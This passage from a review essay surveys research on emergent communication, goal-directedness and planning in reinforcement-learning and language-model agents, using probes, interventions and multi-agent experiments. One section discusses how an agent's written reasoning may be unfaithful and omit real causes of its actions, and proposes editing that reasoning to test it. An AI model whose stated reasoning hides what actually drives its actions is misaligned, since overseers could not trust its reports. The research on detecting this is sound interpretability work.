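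Agents that couldn't remember earlier turns chose correctly 84.8 per cent of the time without a communication channel and 96.9 per cent with one. The first figure is already high because some tools suit most fruits, and the agent with the tools can learn this alone. For agents with a memory, adding a channel raised the figure from 88.5 to 97.4 per cent. Without a channel, these agents had found another way to pass information. For example, the agent with the tools might let the game continue if its first tool had a rounded end, and its partner could then take that into account.

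Bouchacourt and Baroni counted a game as bilateral communication if at least one message in each direction had a clear effect on what the partner did or sent next. Among agents without memory, 88 per cent of games met this test when the channel was open, compared with 1.4 per cent when closed. So the messages made a difference in both directions, and the higher score was not due to having a larger network with more inputs.

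Bouchacourt and Baroni also trained a separate program to guess the objects from the symbols. It named the right fruit 37 per cent of the time using only the symbols from the agent with the fruit, compared with about 6 per cent for guesses based on how common each fruit was. It still got the fruit right 14 per cent of the time using only the symbols from the agent with the tools, although that agent never saw the fruit. They suggest this may come from a correlation between fruits and tools in the data, or that the agent may be doing something like asking questions. It could also be repeating information it had received a turn earlier.

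A real question would be interesting for the debate over agency because the point of a question is to get a reply. If the agent with the tools sends a symbol to find out about the fruit, it should stop sending that symbol when it can see the fruit itself.

These agents probably have goals in Butlin's modest sense, because a message changes what its sender will receive next, and training credits the final result to every message along the way. This conclusion is based on how the agents learned, so it doesn't depend on measurements of their influence on each other.

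### How communication depends on the reward

If signals exist because of what they achieve, they should disappear when they no longer help the sender. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence for this. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each has its own private values for the three items. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. In one version, the proposals are hidden, but the agents can exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. These strings are "cheap talk", which means sending them carries no penalty and commits the sender to nothing, and they may be false.

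Self-interested agents each received the value of their own share as reward. The agents that Cao and colleagues call prosocial each received the sum of the two shares. "Prosocial" here describes only the reward formula, not whether the agents value each other's success. The table shows the joint reward as a percentage of the best possible.

| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% |
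| Prosocial | 95% | 99% |

The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns taking everything. In the prosocial pairs, a separate program could recover the second agent's private values from the messages with 81 per cent accuracy, where chance was about 20 per cent. It could recover the first agent's values with only 26 per cent accuracy. So the second agent disclosed its values and the first worked out the division, although nobody assigned them these roles. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the result for self-interested agents agrees with game theory, which predicts that cheap talk will break down when interests diverge far enough.

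In the scrambled games, signals appeared even though they couldn't affect anything. The prosocial agents' signals appeared only under a reward that made them worth sending and heeding, which supports the view that they have a function. This doesn't show that a trained agent sends a signal because of what it expects to gain, since the comparison is between pairs that trained separately under different rewards. Changing the reward would affect an urn sender in much the same way. If its receiver won a ball for every mismatch, the two could hardly settle on a code. To test the trained agent, researchers could tell it between episodes that its partner's share no longer counted, then check whether it stopped disclosing its values.

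### Training agents to signal and listen

Agents that share a reward often fail to communicate too. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why independent learners get stuck. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that state 1 comes up 70 per cent of the time. A listener that hears only noise should always choose act 1, which wins 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose the speaker starts to send A in state 1 and B in state 2, but gets it right only 60 per cent of the time. When the listener receives B, state 1 is still the more likely state:

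(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61.

The listener should therefore keep choosing act 1 whatever it hears. Listening increases the reward only when the speaker is right more than 70 per cent of the time. Until then, the messages don't change what the listener does, so the speaker gets no extra reward for becoming more consistent. Many training methods make consistency even harder to reach by encouraging the speaker to vary its messages so that it keeps exploring.

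Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training objective to help agents learn to communicate. One favours speakers whose messages vary with the situation. The other favours listeners that act differently than they would have without the messages. They tested the terms on a task in which two agents each see one handwritten digit and the listener has to give the sum. They also used a longer treasure hunt on a grid, where agents trained with the added terms communicated more consistently and performed better.

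Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of satisfying the two terms are useless for the task. The terms only get the agents to use the channel, so that the ordinary reward can then shape a helpful code. But positive signalling and positive listening are then poor evidence of anything further, because the agents were trained directly to show both. Eccles and colleagues describe their method in Paul Grice's language, with a speaker who aims to be informative and a listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperating. In the experiment, these are descriptions of two formulas that the researchers chose, and the formulas would work just as well on agents with no intentions.

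Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already gone further and made influence part of the reward. In their experiments, five agents gather apples, and each earns a point for every apple it collects. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, where there are no apples to collect. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many in one place. The reward for sending messages is

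r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the apples, c is the influence of the agent's last message on what the others do, and α and β are weights. To calculate c, the program compares the others' probabilities of acting in various ways with what those probabilities would have been, on average, across the messages the agent might have sent.

By the end of training, groups of agents with both a communication channel and a reward for influence earned a total reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for groups with neither. Because the groups differ in both respects, these figures don't isolate the effect of the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with a channel but no influence reward, and the influence-rewarded agents learned faster and earned more than these for most of training.

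In Cleanup, the best results came with α = 0, which meant that the part of the network that chose the messages received nothing for apples and was rewarded only for changing what other agents did. If any reward could by itself give an agent the aim of affecting others through signals, this one would, but the agent can earn it without predicting anyone's response. It can repeat symbols that changed other agents' actions in the past, just as the urn sender repeats symbols that succeeded. In one version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions, but it used the predictions to calculate its reward, not to look ahead before choosing.

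Jaques and colleagues argue that such a reward shouldn't produce messages that manipulate others for no benefit. They reason that listeners' actions are trained only to get apples, so listeners will learn to ignore messages that don't help with that. In line with this, a sender's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Across 100 training settings for each game, agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Part of this correlation could arise because some settings made agents better at everything, including listening.

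A side experiment shows how easy it is to attribute the wrong goal to an agent. One agent is shut in a box, and the other can either let it out or go on eating apples, which never run out. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. A partner that is free to move offers more opportunity for influence than one in a box, so the agents may have opened the box for that reason rather than out of kindness. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions could also be uncooperative. One could test which goal best describes the agent by giving it a way to influence its partner that leaves the partner worse off.

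### Partners who have never met

Two recent experiments test what agents have learned by giving them new partners. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts the sender and receiver of a Lewis game in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or a green state, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. The sender never sees what the receiver does, and neither knows in advance which act suits which state. They learn only whether they have won. The agents swap roles from round to round, and each keeps separate records of how it uses a signal as a sender and as a receiver.

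Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Two agents could settle on these habits:

| | Sends in red | Sends in green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | X | Y | closes | opens |
| Agent 2 | Y | X | opens | closes |

They win every round. Yet agent 1 sends X in red, and if it received X itself, it would close the switch and lose. Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment with two agents 1,000 times. The pairs reached full reward, but only about 40 per cent of them used the signals in the same way throughout, while in another 40 per cent or so the two agents always used them in opposite ways. (One of the measures in the experiment has the name "intent met". It records whether the sender would have done what the receiver did, and doesn't detect an intention in either of them.)

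When a third agent joined, the groups recovered to only about 80 per cent of the maximum reward, even after 10,000 more rounds. The newcomer can't communicate reliably with both agents in the table, because X means red when agent 1 sends it and green when agent 2 does, and the newcomer can't tell who sent it. Groups that began with three agents who all played each other nearly always developed a shared code and adapted well to a fourth.

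Three agents are enough to force a single shared code if every pair plays together. Agent i uses code sᵢ to send and code hᵢ to receive. Two agents need s₁ = h₂ and s₂ = h₁, so s₁ and s₂ can differ. Three agents need s₁ = h₂ = h₃, s₂ = h₁ = h₃ and s₃ = h₁ = h₂, which makes all six codes the same. If two of the three never play each other, the codes can differ again, and Kondylidis and colleagues found that the misunderstandings came back.

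The design bears clearly on communicative intention, because the agents cooperate perfectly through signals without needing any idea of what the signals get their partners to do. A sender never sees what its partner does, so it can't learn from experience that X makes the partner open the switch. It can learn only that sending X in red is followed by a win. It could guess the partner's response from how it would respond to X itself, but that guess would be wrong in half of the cases, and the sender would still win.

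In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) found something similar with neural networks in a more complex setting. Two agents move around a grid of 25 squares, each seeing only the squares next to it. Two items have different scores, and each agent learns the score of only one. To succeed, the agents have to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each can send one of four symbols. The agents train independently and share no weights.

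In experiments by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, pairs that trained together succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, but an agent paired with an exact copy of itself succeeded only 6.5 per cent of the time. Success with a copy rose to 94.4 per cent with three agents in the group, as the algebra above would suggest, and to 96.8 per cent for pairs that also practised with their own copies during training. Bouchacourt and Baroni had seen a milder version of the problem in the fruit game, where agents playing with their own copies picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, less often than with no channel.

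People can often predict how others will take a remark by imagining hearing it themselves. An agent that can't cooperate with its own copy isn't successfully choosing its messages this way, though it might still predict its usual partner's response by some other method.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also arranged 15 agents in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours. Agents that also trained with copies of themselves could cooperate to some extent with agents they had never met, though less well the further apart they were in the ring. This shows that a code can spread beyond the pairs that formed it, and makes it less likely that each agent had merely memorised one partner's quirks.

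The paper claims that its agents' communication has several other features of human language, including displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not here and now. In the game that tests displacement, two items appear at different times while the agents can't move. The agents must later collect the items in the order they appeared, and can exchange messages only when side by side. A simple statistical model could predict from the messages, better than chance, when and where the items had appeared.

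This shows that the messages carry information about the past, but Lowe and colleagues' warning still applies. Each of these agents also produces its acts and messages from the same internal state, so information about the items could leak into the messages without the partner using it. Partners probably did use some of it, because the agents succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time even though an agent often sees only one of the items appear. Even so, an agent that remembers seeing an item and later sends the symbol that training has attached to it would produce the same data as one that wants its partner to know.

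### Testing the sender

Suppose a coin toss replaces the sender in the worked example above and chooses between the two messages. The causal influence is still 0.53 bits, because the measure depends on how the listener responds and how often each message occurs. It can show that messages affect the listener, but not that the sender intends them to. Adding a test of positive signalling excludes the coin, since its messages don't depend on the state, but not the urns.

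Swapping the listener's code would test whether the sender is trying to bring its partner to the right item. Pairing a trained agent with its own copy comes close to this test, though it wasn't designed to. The agent's weights are fixed, its partner responds to the symbols in an unfamiliar way, and it has up to ten steps to try something else. A sender with that goal might be expected to experiment, and the 6.5 per cent success rate suggests that these agents didn't, or at least not successfully.

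But that is weak evidence that they had no such goal. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues made the agents invisible to each other to stop them from communicating through movement, so a sender couldn't see its partner walking the wrong way. The sender had also trained with only one partner, so it had never had a reason to doubt that its symbols would work. A fairer test would let the sender see how its partner responds, as in the test with a fetcher that hears A as B. It would also train the sender with partners who use many different codes, and hold back a few codes for testing.

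## Evidence from inside the agents

When a sender keeps using the same code with an unfamiliar partner, it may not be predicting the effects of its signals at all. Or it may predict its usual partner's responses well but be unable to detect that the partner has changed. Both senders would emit the same symbols, so they must differ in how they choose them. Researchers can look for this difference because they can read and alter every number in a trained network, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain.

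### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Researchers run the network through many episodes, record its activations (the numbers its units produce), label each record with the fact they are interested in, and train the probe to recover the label. A linear probe computes a score for each label k,

score_k = w_k · g,

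where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and it picks the label with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple on purpose. A powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself, while a linear one succeeds only if the network has already made the fact fairly explicit. They often train a second probe on the network's input for comparison.

But a network can carry information it never uses. Imagine a scout with only two internal numbers. The first is 1 if the food is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second is 1 if the fetcher already knows where the food is and −1 if it doesn't. The scout sends A if the first number is positive and B otherwise. A probe could tell from the second number, with perfect accuracy, whether the fetcher knows where the food is, even though that number has no effect on the signal. Lowe and colleagues' agents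 sent informative messages that no receiver used, and one layer of a network can likewise pass on information that later layers don't use.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses part of its internal state by changing that part and watching the behaviour. Flipping the scout's second number changes nothing, so the scout doesn't use it, whereas flipping the first turns A into B. In a large network, researchers can add w_k, the direction that the probe learned for label k, to the activations g. Any large enough change to the activations may disrupt the network, so in a good experiment researchers also try random directions of the same size, and predict a particular change in behaviour.

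### What agents represent about their partners

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents exchange no messages, but each benefits from knowing where the others are heading. After training, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would end up covering.

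The first agents that Matiisen and colleagues trained favoured particular landmarks. In the episodes where each landmark ended up with one agent, the third agent was at the same landmark 99 per cent of the time, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always choosing that landmark, without using any information from the partner's network. The researchers therefore trained new agents whose order changed at random from episode to episode, so that none could rely on a partner's fixed habits. Probes on the first hidden layer of these agents were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They beat chance from the first time step and did better than probes on the raw observations.

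Part of that score could still come from the agent's own plans. If the three agents always finish at different landmarks, a state that encodes only the agent's own destination leaves two possibilities for each partner, so a guess would be right half the time. The agent's own destination therefore can't fully explain scores near 70 per cent.

Matiisen and colleagues also gave trained agents two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. The group covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when the only free one was the third agent's favourite, but in only 5 and 2 per cent when it was one of the others. Agents trained in random order did about as well with scripted partners as with trained ones. They may have used their representations of others' destinations, but they could also have simply steered away from landmarks that others were approaching. Nobody altered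 the represented destinations to see whether the agents changed course, so the evidence does not justify calling this "modelling intentions".

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) studied whether an agent can learn to act on what another agent can see. They adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. In the simulation, the trained agent gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it. The dominant agent did not learn. The best trained agents took the food in 93.4 per cent of the cases where they should have, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the cases where they shouldn't have.

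Those agents saw the world from their own position and moved relative to the direction they were facing. Labash and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed map view, fixed compass directions for movement, or both, and none of these learned the task well. Yet in three of the four types of agent, a linear probe could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food. At least two types therefore encoded this information without using it to perform well.

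Even the successful agents may represent only a geometrical relation between the dominant's position, its orientation and the food. Labash and colleagues call the agents' achievement "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents trained extensively on the task they were tested on, while children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training. A useful further test would put a screen between the dominant and the food. An agent that tracked what the dominant sees should then eat food that the dominant faces but can't see.

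### Whether signalling requires a model of the partner

If agents could learn to signal only by modelling each other, a working code would itself be evidence of such models. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, argue for something close to this when signals have a cost. Their speaker sees state 1 or 2 and sends X, Y or nothing. The listener can pay to listen, and then guesses the state. Both gain a point for a correct guess and lose one for a wrong guess. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the speaker sends X in states 1 and 2, and q_X and q_Y the chances that the listener guesses "1" after X and after Y. If they communicate, their average reward before costs is

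(p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y).

All four chances start between 0.4 and 0.6, so this product is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each signal carries a penalty of 0.1, even a speaker with the most favorable starting chances loses 0.06 per signal at first, although it would gain 0.9 per signal once a code was established. An agent that only follows its reward is therefore likely to stop signaling before a code can form.

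Agents can avoid this problem by modelling their partner. A speaker with what Lőrincz and colleagues call a 1-step model estimates how the listener responds to each signal and chooses the best signal for those responses. If the listener guesses "1" slightly more often after X than after Y, the speaker should send X every time in state 1 and Y every time in state 2, which immediately turns a slight preference into a consistent code. A speaker with a 2-step model assumes that the listener will adapt to it, so it keeps its own initial preference. This works very quickly with a 1-step partner. When both agents used 2-step models, each kept its own preference and expected the other to adapt, so they reached a code only when their initial preferences happened to match, in about half of the runs.

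Agents without models succeeded less often as the cost of communicating rose. Agents with models, except the 2-step pairs, learned to communicate even at high costs. But the paper's title is too strong for the cases that matter most here. Lőrincz and colleagues acknowledge that agents with the same reward can learn by ordinary methods without directly modelling each other. The urns do so when signals have no cost. The "mind model" in these simulations is also not very mind-like. It consists of a count of the partner's past responses and access to its reward, and the researchers supplied the procedure for using both.

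In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) built a richer model into their agents. Suppose a teacher can use only one word to get a student to pick out a blue sphere from a group that also contains a red sphere and a blue cone. "Blue" fits both the blue sphere and the cone, but a helpful teacher who meant the cone would have said "cone", so a student who takes this into account will choose the sphere.

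Yuan and colleagues' teacher keeps an estimate of the student's belief about the target. Before sending a message, it predicts the belief each possible message would produce and favours messages whose predicted results have the highest value. Training alternates between the two agents. The teacher first learns to name a feature unique to the target, if one exists. The student then learns to rule out any object whose unique feature the teacher hasn't named, so the remaining messages can be used to identify harder targets.

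With seven candidates, the student chose correctly this often:

| Design | Number sets, all games | Number sets, hardest tenth | Images, all games | Images, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender sees only the target | 64.2% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Sender sees all the candidates | 80.8% | 66.2% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
| Sender also models the student's belief | 93.2% | 88.3% | 97.4% | 94.1% |

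The gain is largest in the hardest games, where the candidates resemble each other most. The designs also differ in how the agents train, so the belief model may not explain all of the gain. Still, the teacher is an unusually clear case of a sender that chooses a message for its predicted effect on someone's belief, because Yuan and colleagues wrote this step into the algorithm and gave the teacher the student's actual belief after every message during training. The results show that a belief model is useful, but not that reward alone would produce one.

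### Plans in agents trained without a world model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that reward can produce planning that nobody built in. The paper examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by a model-free method, and its network performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

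Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To find plans, they trained one set of probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe with five possible answers needs only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, and their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

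The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, an obvious but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation, as we would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

To alter the agent's plans, the researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route at its start. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take.

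| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so comparing against them is essential. The effect is still convincing because the agent carried out the other plan to the end rather than merely making mistakes. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker because it rests largely on examples.

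In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained part of how a Sokoban network of this kind works. Particular channels of its memory store planned moves. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, and they extend a path step by step. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned model of how the world changes. So a network trained by a model-free method can contain some of the components of a model-based one.

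This result weakens the objection that a finished policy only executes old responses, because the agent works out a new plan for each puzzle even though its weights are fixed. It is less clear how widely the result applies, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, which suits such plans well. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that forage among predators and see only part of their surroundings. No plan in any of these tasks depends on how a partner responds to a signal.

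### Detecting a goal without knowing which one

Bush and colleagues knew what to look for because Sokoban has obvious plans. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying the goal. In their simplest experiments, they generated some policies at random and others by assigning random rewards to a few transitions in a small world and solving for the best policy. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy being from the second group, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 gives 1 and 0.8 gives 4. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often.

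Xu and Rivera restricted rewards to a few places because such rewards should favour policies that look far ahead. They applied this idea to LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, by training copies of it on mathematics problems. Some copies were scored on every token (a word or part of one), and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the activations from one set of problems could rank copies trained on another set. It gave the one-token copies the highest probability of sparse training, followed by the ten-token copies and then those scored on every token.

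This regularity is real, but calling it goal-directedness relies on a doubtful analogy. All the copies learned to predict tokens in text written by someone else, and on Butlin's account neither kind of training would produce an agent. The classifier may instead be detecting how much feedback each example provided.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that their objection about granularity also applies to such classifiers, which can't distinguish a goal from a slightly finer or coarser one. They add that different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, and that a goal may depend on things outside the system. In their example, a mouse gets cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow.

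To test whether goals can be found in a network's parameters, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then used another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect one detector to work on every network, but it is weaker evidence against probes like those of Bush and colleagues, who trained theirs on the activations of a single agent and checked the result by intervening. Rajcic and Søgaard make another point that seems stronger, citing research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task. An animal or a network could be guided towards a goal in this way without representing the goal itself, so an unsuccessful search for a goal wouldn't show that it has none.

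Interventions can narrow the choice between finer and coarser goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies tasks that break down into smaller steps, such as writing a sorting program. It identifies parts of a language model that encode the next step, and finds that this encoding can trigger the same step in a different programming language, where the model has to write different tokens. So the encoding represents something more general than a particular string of text, though many finer distinctions remain unresolved.

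Even when a probe finds a goal in a network's activations, the goal may not be the network's own. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict goal-directed behaviour from records that didn't label the sub-goals. Linear probes could still read the sub-goals from its activations, with accuracy rising from 30 to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network. Representing the aims behind behaviour helps to predict it, so a language model trained on human writing might represent a writer's goal without pursuing it.

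### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be faithful, that is, it may not identify what actually produced the action. For example, an agent might write "I'll tell my partner where the key is so that it can open the door" and then send the location. A model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whatever led to the message, so written reasoning doesn't make probes unnecessary.

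*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in a navigation task. The predictions were based on the model's activations before and after it wrote its reasoning. The simplest probe predicted the next move correctly 45.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 50.6 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A slightly larger probe reached 66.5 per cent afterwards. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing, and it came from the activations before the reasoning.

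The model therefore carried information about where it would go before it wrote any explanation. The explanation could still be true. A person who is leaning toward a choice can give her real reasons for it, and the model may have represented a likely move without yet being committed to it. The experiment did not test whether the explanation was faithful, but it is evidence against treating the text as a complete record of how the model chose.

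Reading an agent's written reasoning more closely won't settle whether it reflects what causes the agent's behaviour, because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, manual analysis of reasoning logs is highly subjective. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning, much as their Sokoban agent revises its plans. But in the Sokoban agent, they changed the plan and saw the behaviour follow. The equivalent test for written reasoning is to edit it. If the agent writes that its partner doesn't know where the key is, researchers could change this to say that the partner does know, and see whether the agent still sends the message. They could also change something the agent never mentions in its reasoning, such as a hint in the instructions. If the message changes but the stated reason stays the same,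 the reasoning omits a cause of the message.

### A message sent for a reason

A scout sends A for a reason only if it represents what A will get the fetcher to do and how much the result is worth, and these two representations combine to produce the signal. An internal state that means "send A" is not enough by itself.

Suppose researchers find one direction in a scout's activations that tracks the fetcher's code and another that tracks whether food or water is worth more. The food is on the left and worth more, and the fetcher goes left when it receives A, so the scout sends A. The researchers then change only the scout's internal states, leaving the rooms and the fetcher as they were. In a cruder scout, the same two directions might simply push the output towards B.

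| Internal change | Scout that combines the two facts | Scout in which each change pushes towards B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| Fetcher's code reversed | B | B |
| Water worth more | B | B |
| Both | A | B |

Only the last row of the table distinguishes the two explanations. If the scout represents water as worth more and also represents the fetcher as going right in response to A, then A is the correct signal again. If the two changes simply push the scout towards B, combining them should make B more likely. Random changes of the same size would provide a control, and the researchers should repeat the test with the food on the right.

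A scout that passed the test would signal because of what it represents about the fetcher and the outcome. This is close to what Butlin means when he says that forward search allows action for reasons, though Dung would still ask whether the scout could reflect on those reasons. Passing would also not show whether the scout aims to change what the fetcher believes or only where it goes. To find out, researchers could lock the fetcher in place for one round and reward the pair if the fetcher later remembers where the food was. A scout that represents only the fetcher's movements would have no reason to signal in that round, but one that represents what the fetcher knows would.

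## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the scouts and fetchers, a language-model agent can use a human language before reinforcement learning begins. It can already write "I don't have the key, could you send it?" and give a reason for the request. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks then changes when and how often it writes such messages.

This allows a third explanation besides agency and mere optimisation. The agent may ask for the key because people who lack a key usually ask for one, and the model learned from what people write. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises two forms of this idea. Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the agents who produced their training text, and that a prompt conditions the model on one of those agents. A related view from 2023 is that a language model in conversation plays the part of an agent that the prompt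 specifies, and that much of its apparent pursuit of goals comes from this role-play.

An agent that imitates may still have goals in a modest sense. A good imitation of someone who needs a key has to try a second colleague when the first doesn't answer, so it could pass the tests of persistence and elaboration that Leavens and colleagues gave to chimpanzees. But an imitator's behaviour should change with the description of a situation even when the consequences stay the same, whereas the behaviour of an agent pursuing a goal should depend on the consequences, however the situation is worded, provided the agent can find out about them.

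Language models also bring tendencies of their own to the characters they are prompted to play, although these may be habits rather than goals. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models play characters in 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's action with the action the same model produced without the character's description. At about three-quarters of these points, the model's default action was already one the character would accept. Where the default and the character's action differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on.

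### Four agents and a scratch store

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, removed all mention of partners from the agents' prompts. Each run used four copies of one language model and gave each copy a short arithmetic task. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, agent 2 had to work out C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and agent 0 had to work out C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number, so neither could find the answer alone. The other two agents could solve their problems unaided.

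The four agents also shared a store where they could save values under names of their choice. Nothing in the store showed which agent had written a value, and the prompt presented it as a convenience in the agent's own workspace for avoiding recomputing intermediate results. At each step an agent could list the names in the store, read a value, write a value or submit its answer.

With copies of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the run went like this:

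1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Agent 0 saved C_B as 34, and agent 2 saved C_A as 39. The other two each saved an answer under "eighth_term", so the second replaced the first.
3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and found both halves there.
4. Agent 0 read C_A, and agent 2 read C_B.
5. Both listed the store once more and submitted 39 × 34 = 1326, which is correct.

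Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models this way. The table shows how often at least one agent read a value that another had written, and how often both halves of the pair submitted the right answer. (The totals vary because some models had 100 runs and the researchers excluded runs with technical failures.)

| Model | Read another agent's entry | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
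| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models at the top and those at the bottom differed mainly in whether they left notes, so calling them cooperative and uncooperative could be misleading. In 100 runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never saved the result of their half of the calculation, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs got the right answer in all 50 runs.

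A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. Most of the pattern recurred, but GPT-5.4 mini read another agent's entry 28 percentage points less often, and formatting problems in GPT-5.4's replies ruined 49 of its 50 runs. The two researchers then settled the design of another experiment before running it in both the original and rebuilt versions.

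In some runs of that experiment, each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, with the same prompts and commands. GPT-6 Astra pairs got the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs with the shared store, and in none with private stores. The entries therefore changed what their readers did, so the intervention established positive listening.

Other runs kept the shared store but removed part of the prompt. All the original prompts had told agents to keep working through obstacles and "check your workspace again before submitting". Without the instruction to check again, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every agent still listed the store at the start, when it was empty. With the instruction, 99 and 97 of the 100 agents in interdependent pairs listed it again after their partner had written something,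 and all of them then read the entry, but none did so without the instruction. The number of runs in which an agent wrote to the store also fell, from all 50 to 28 and 23.

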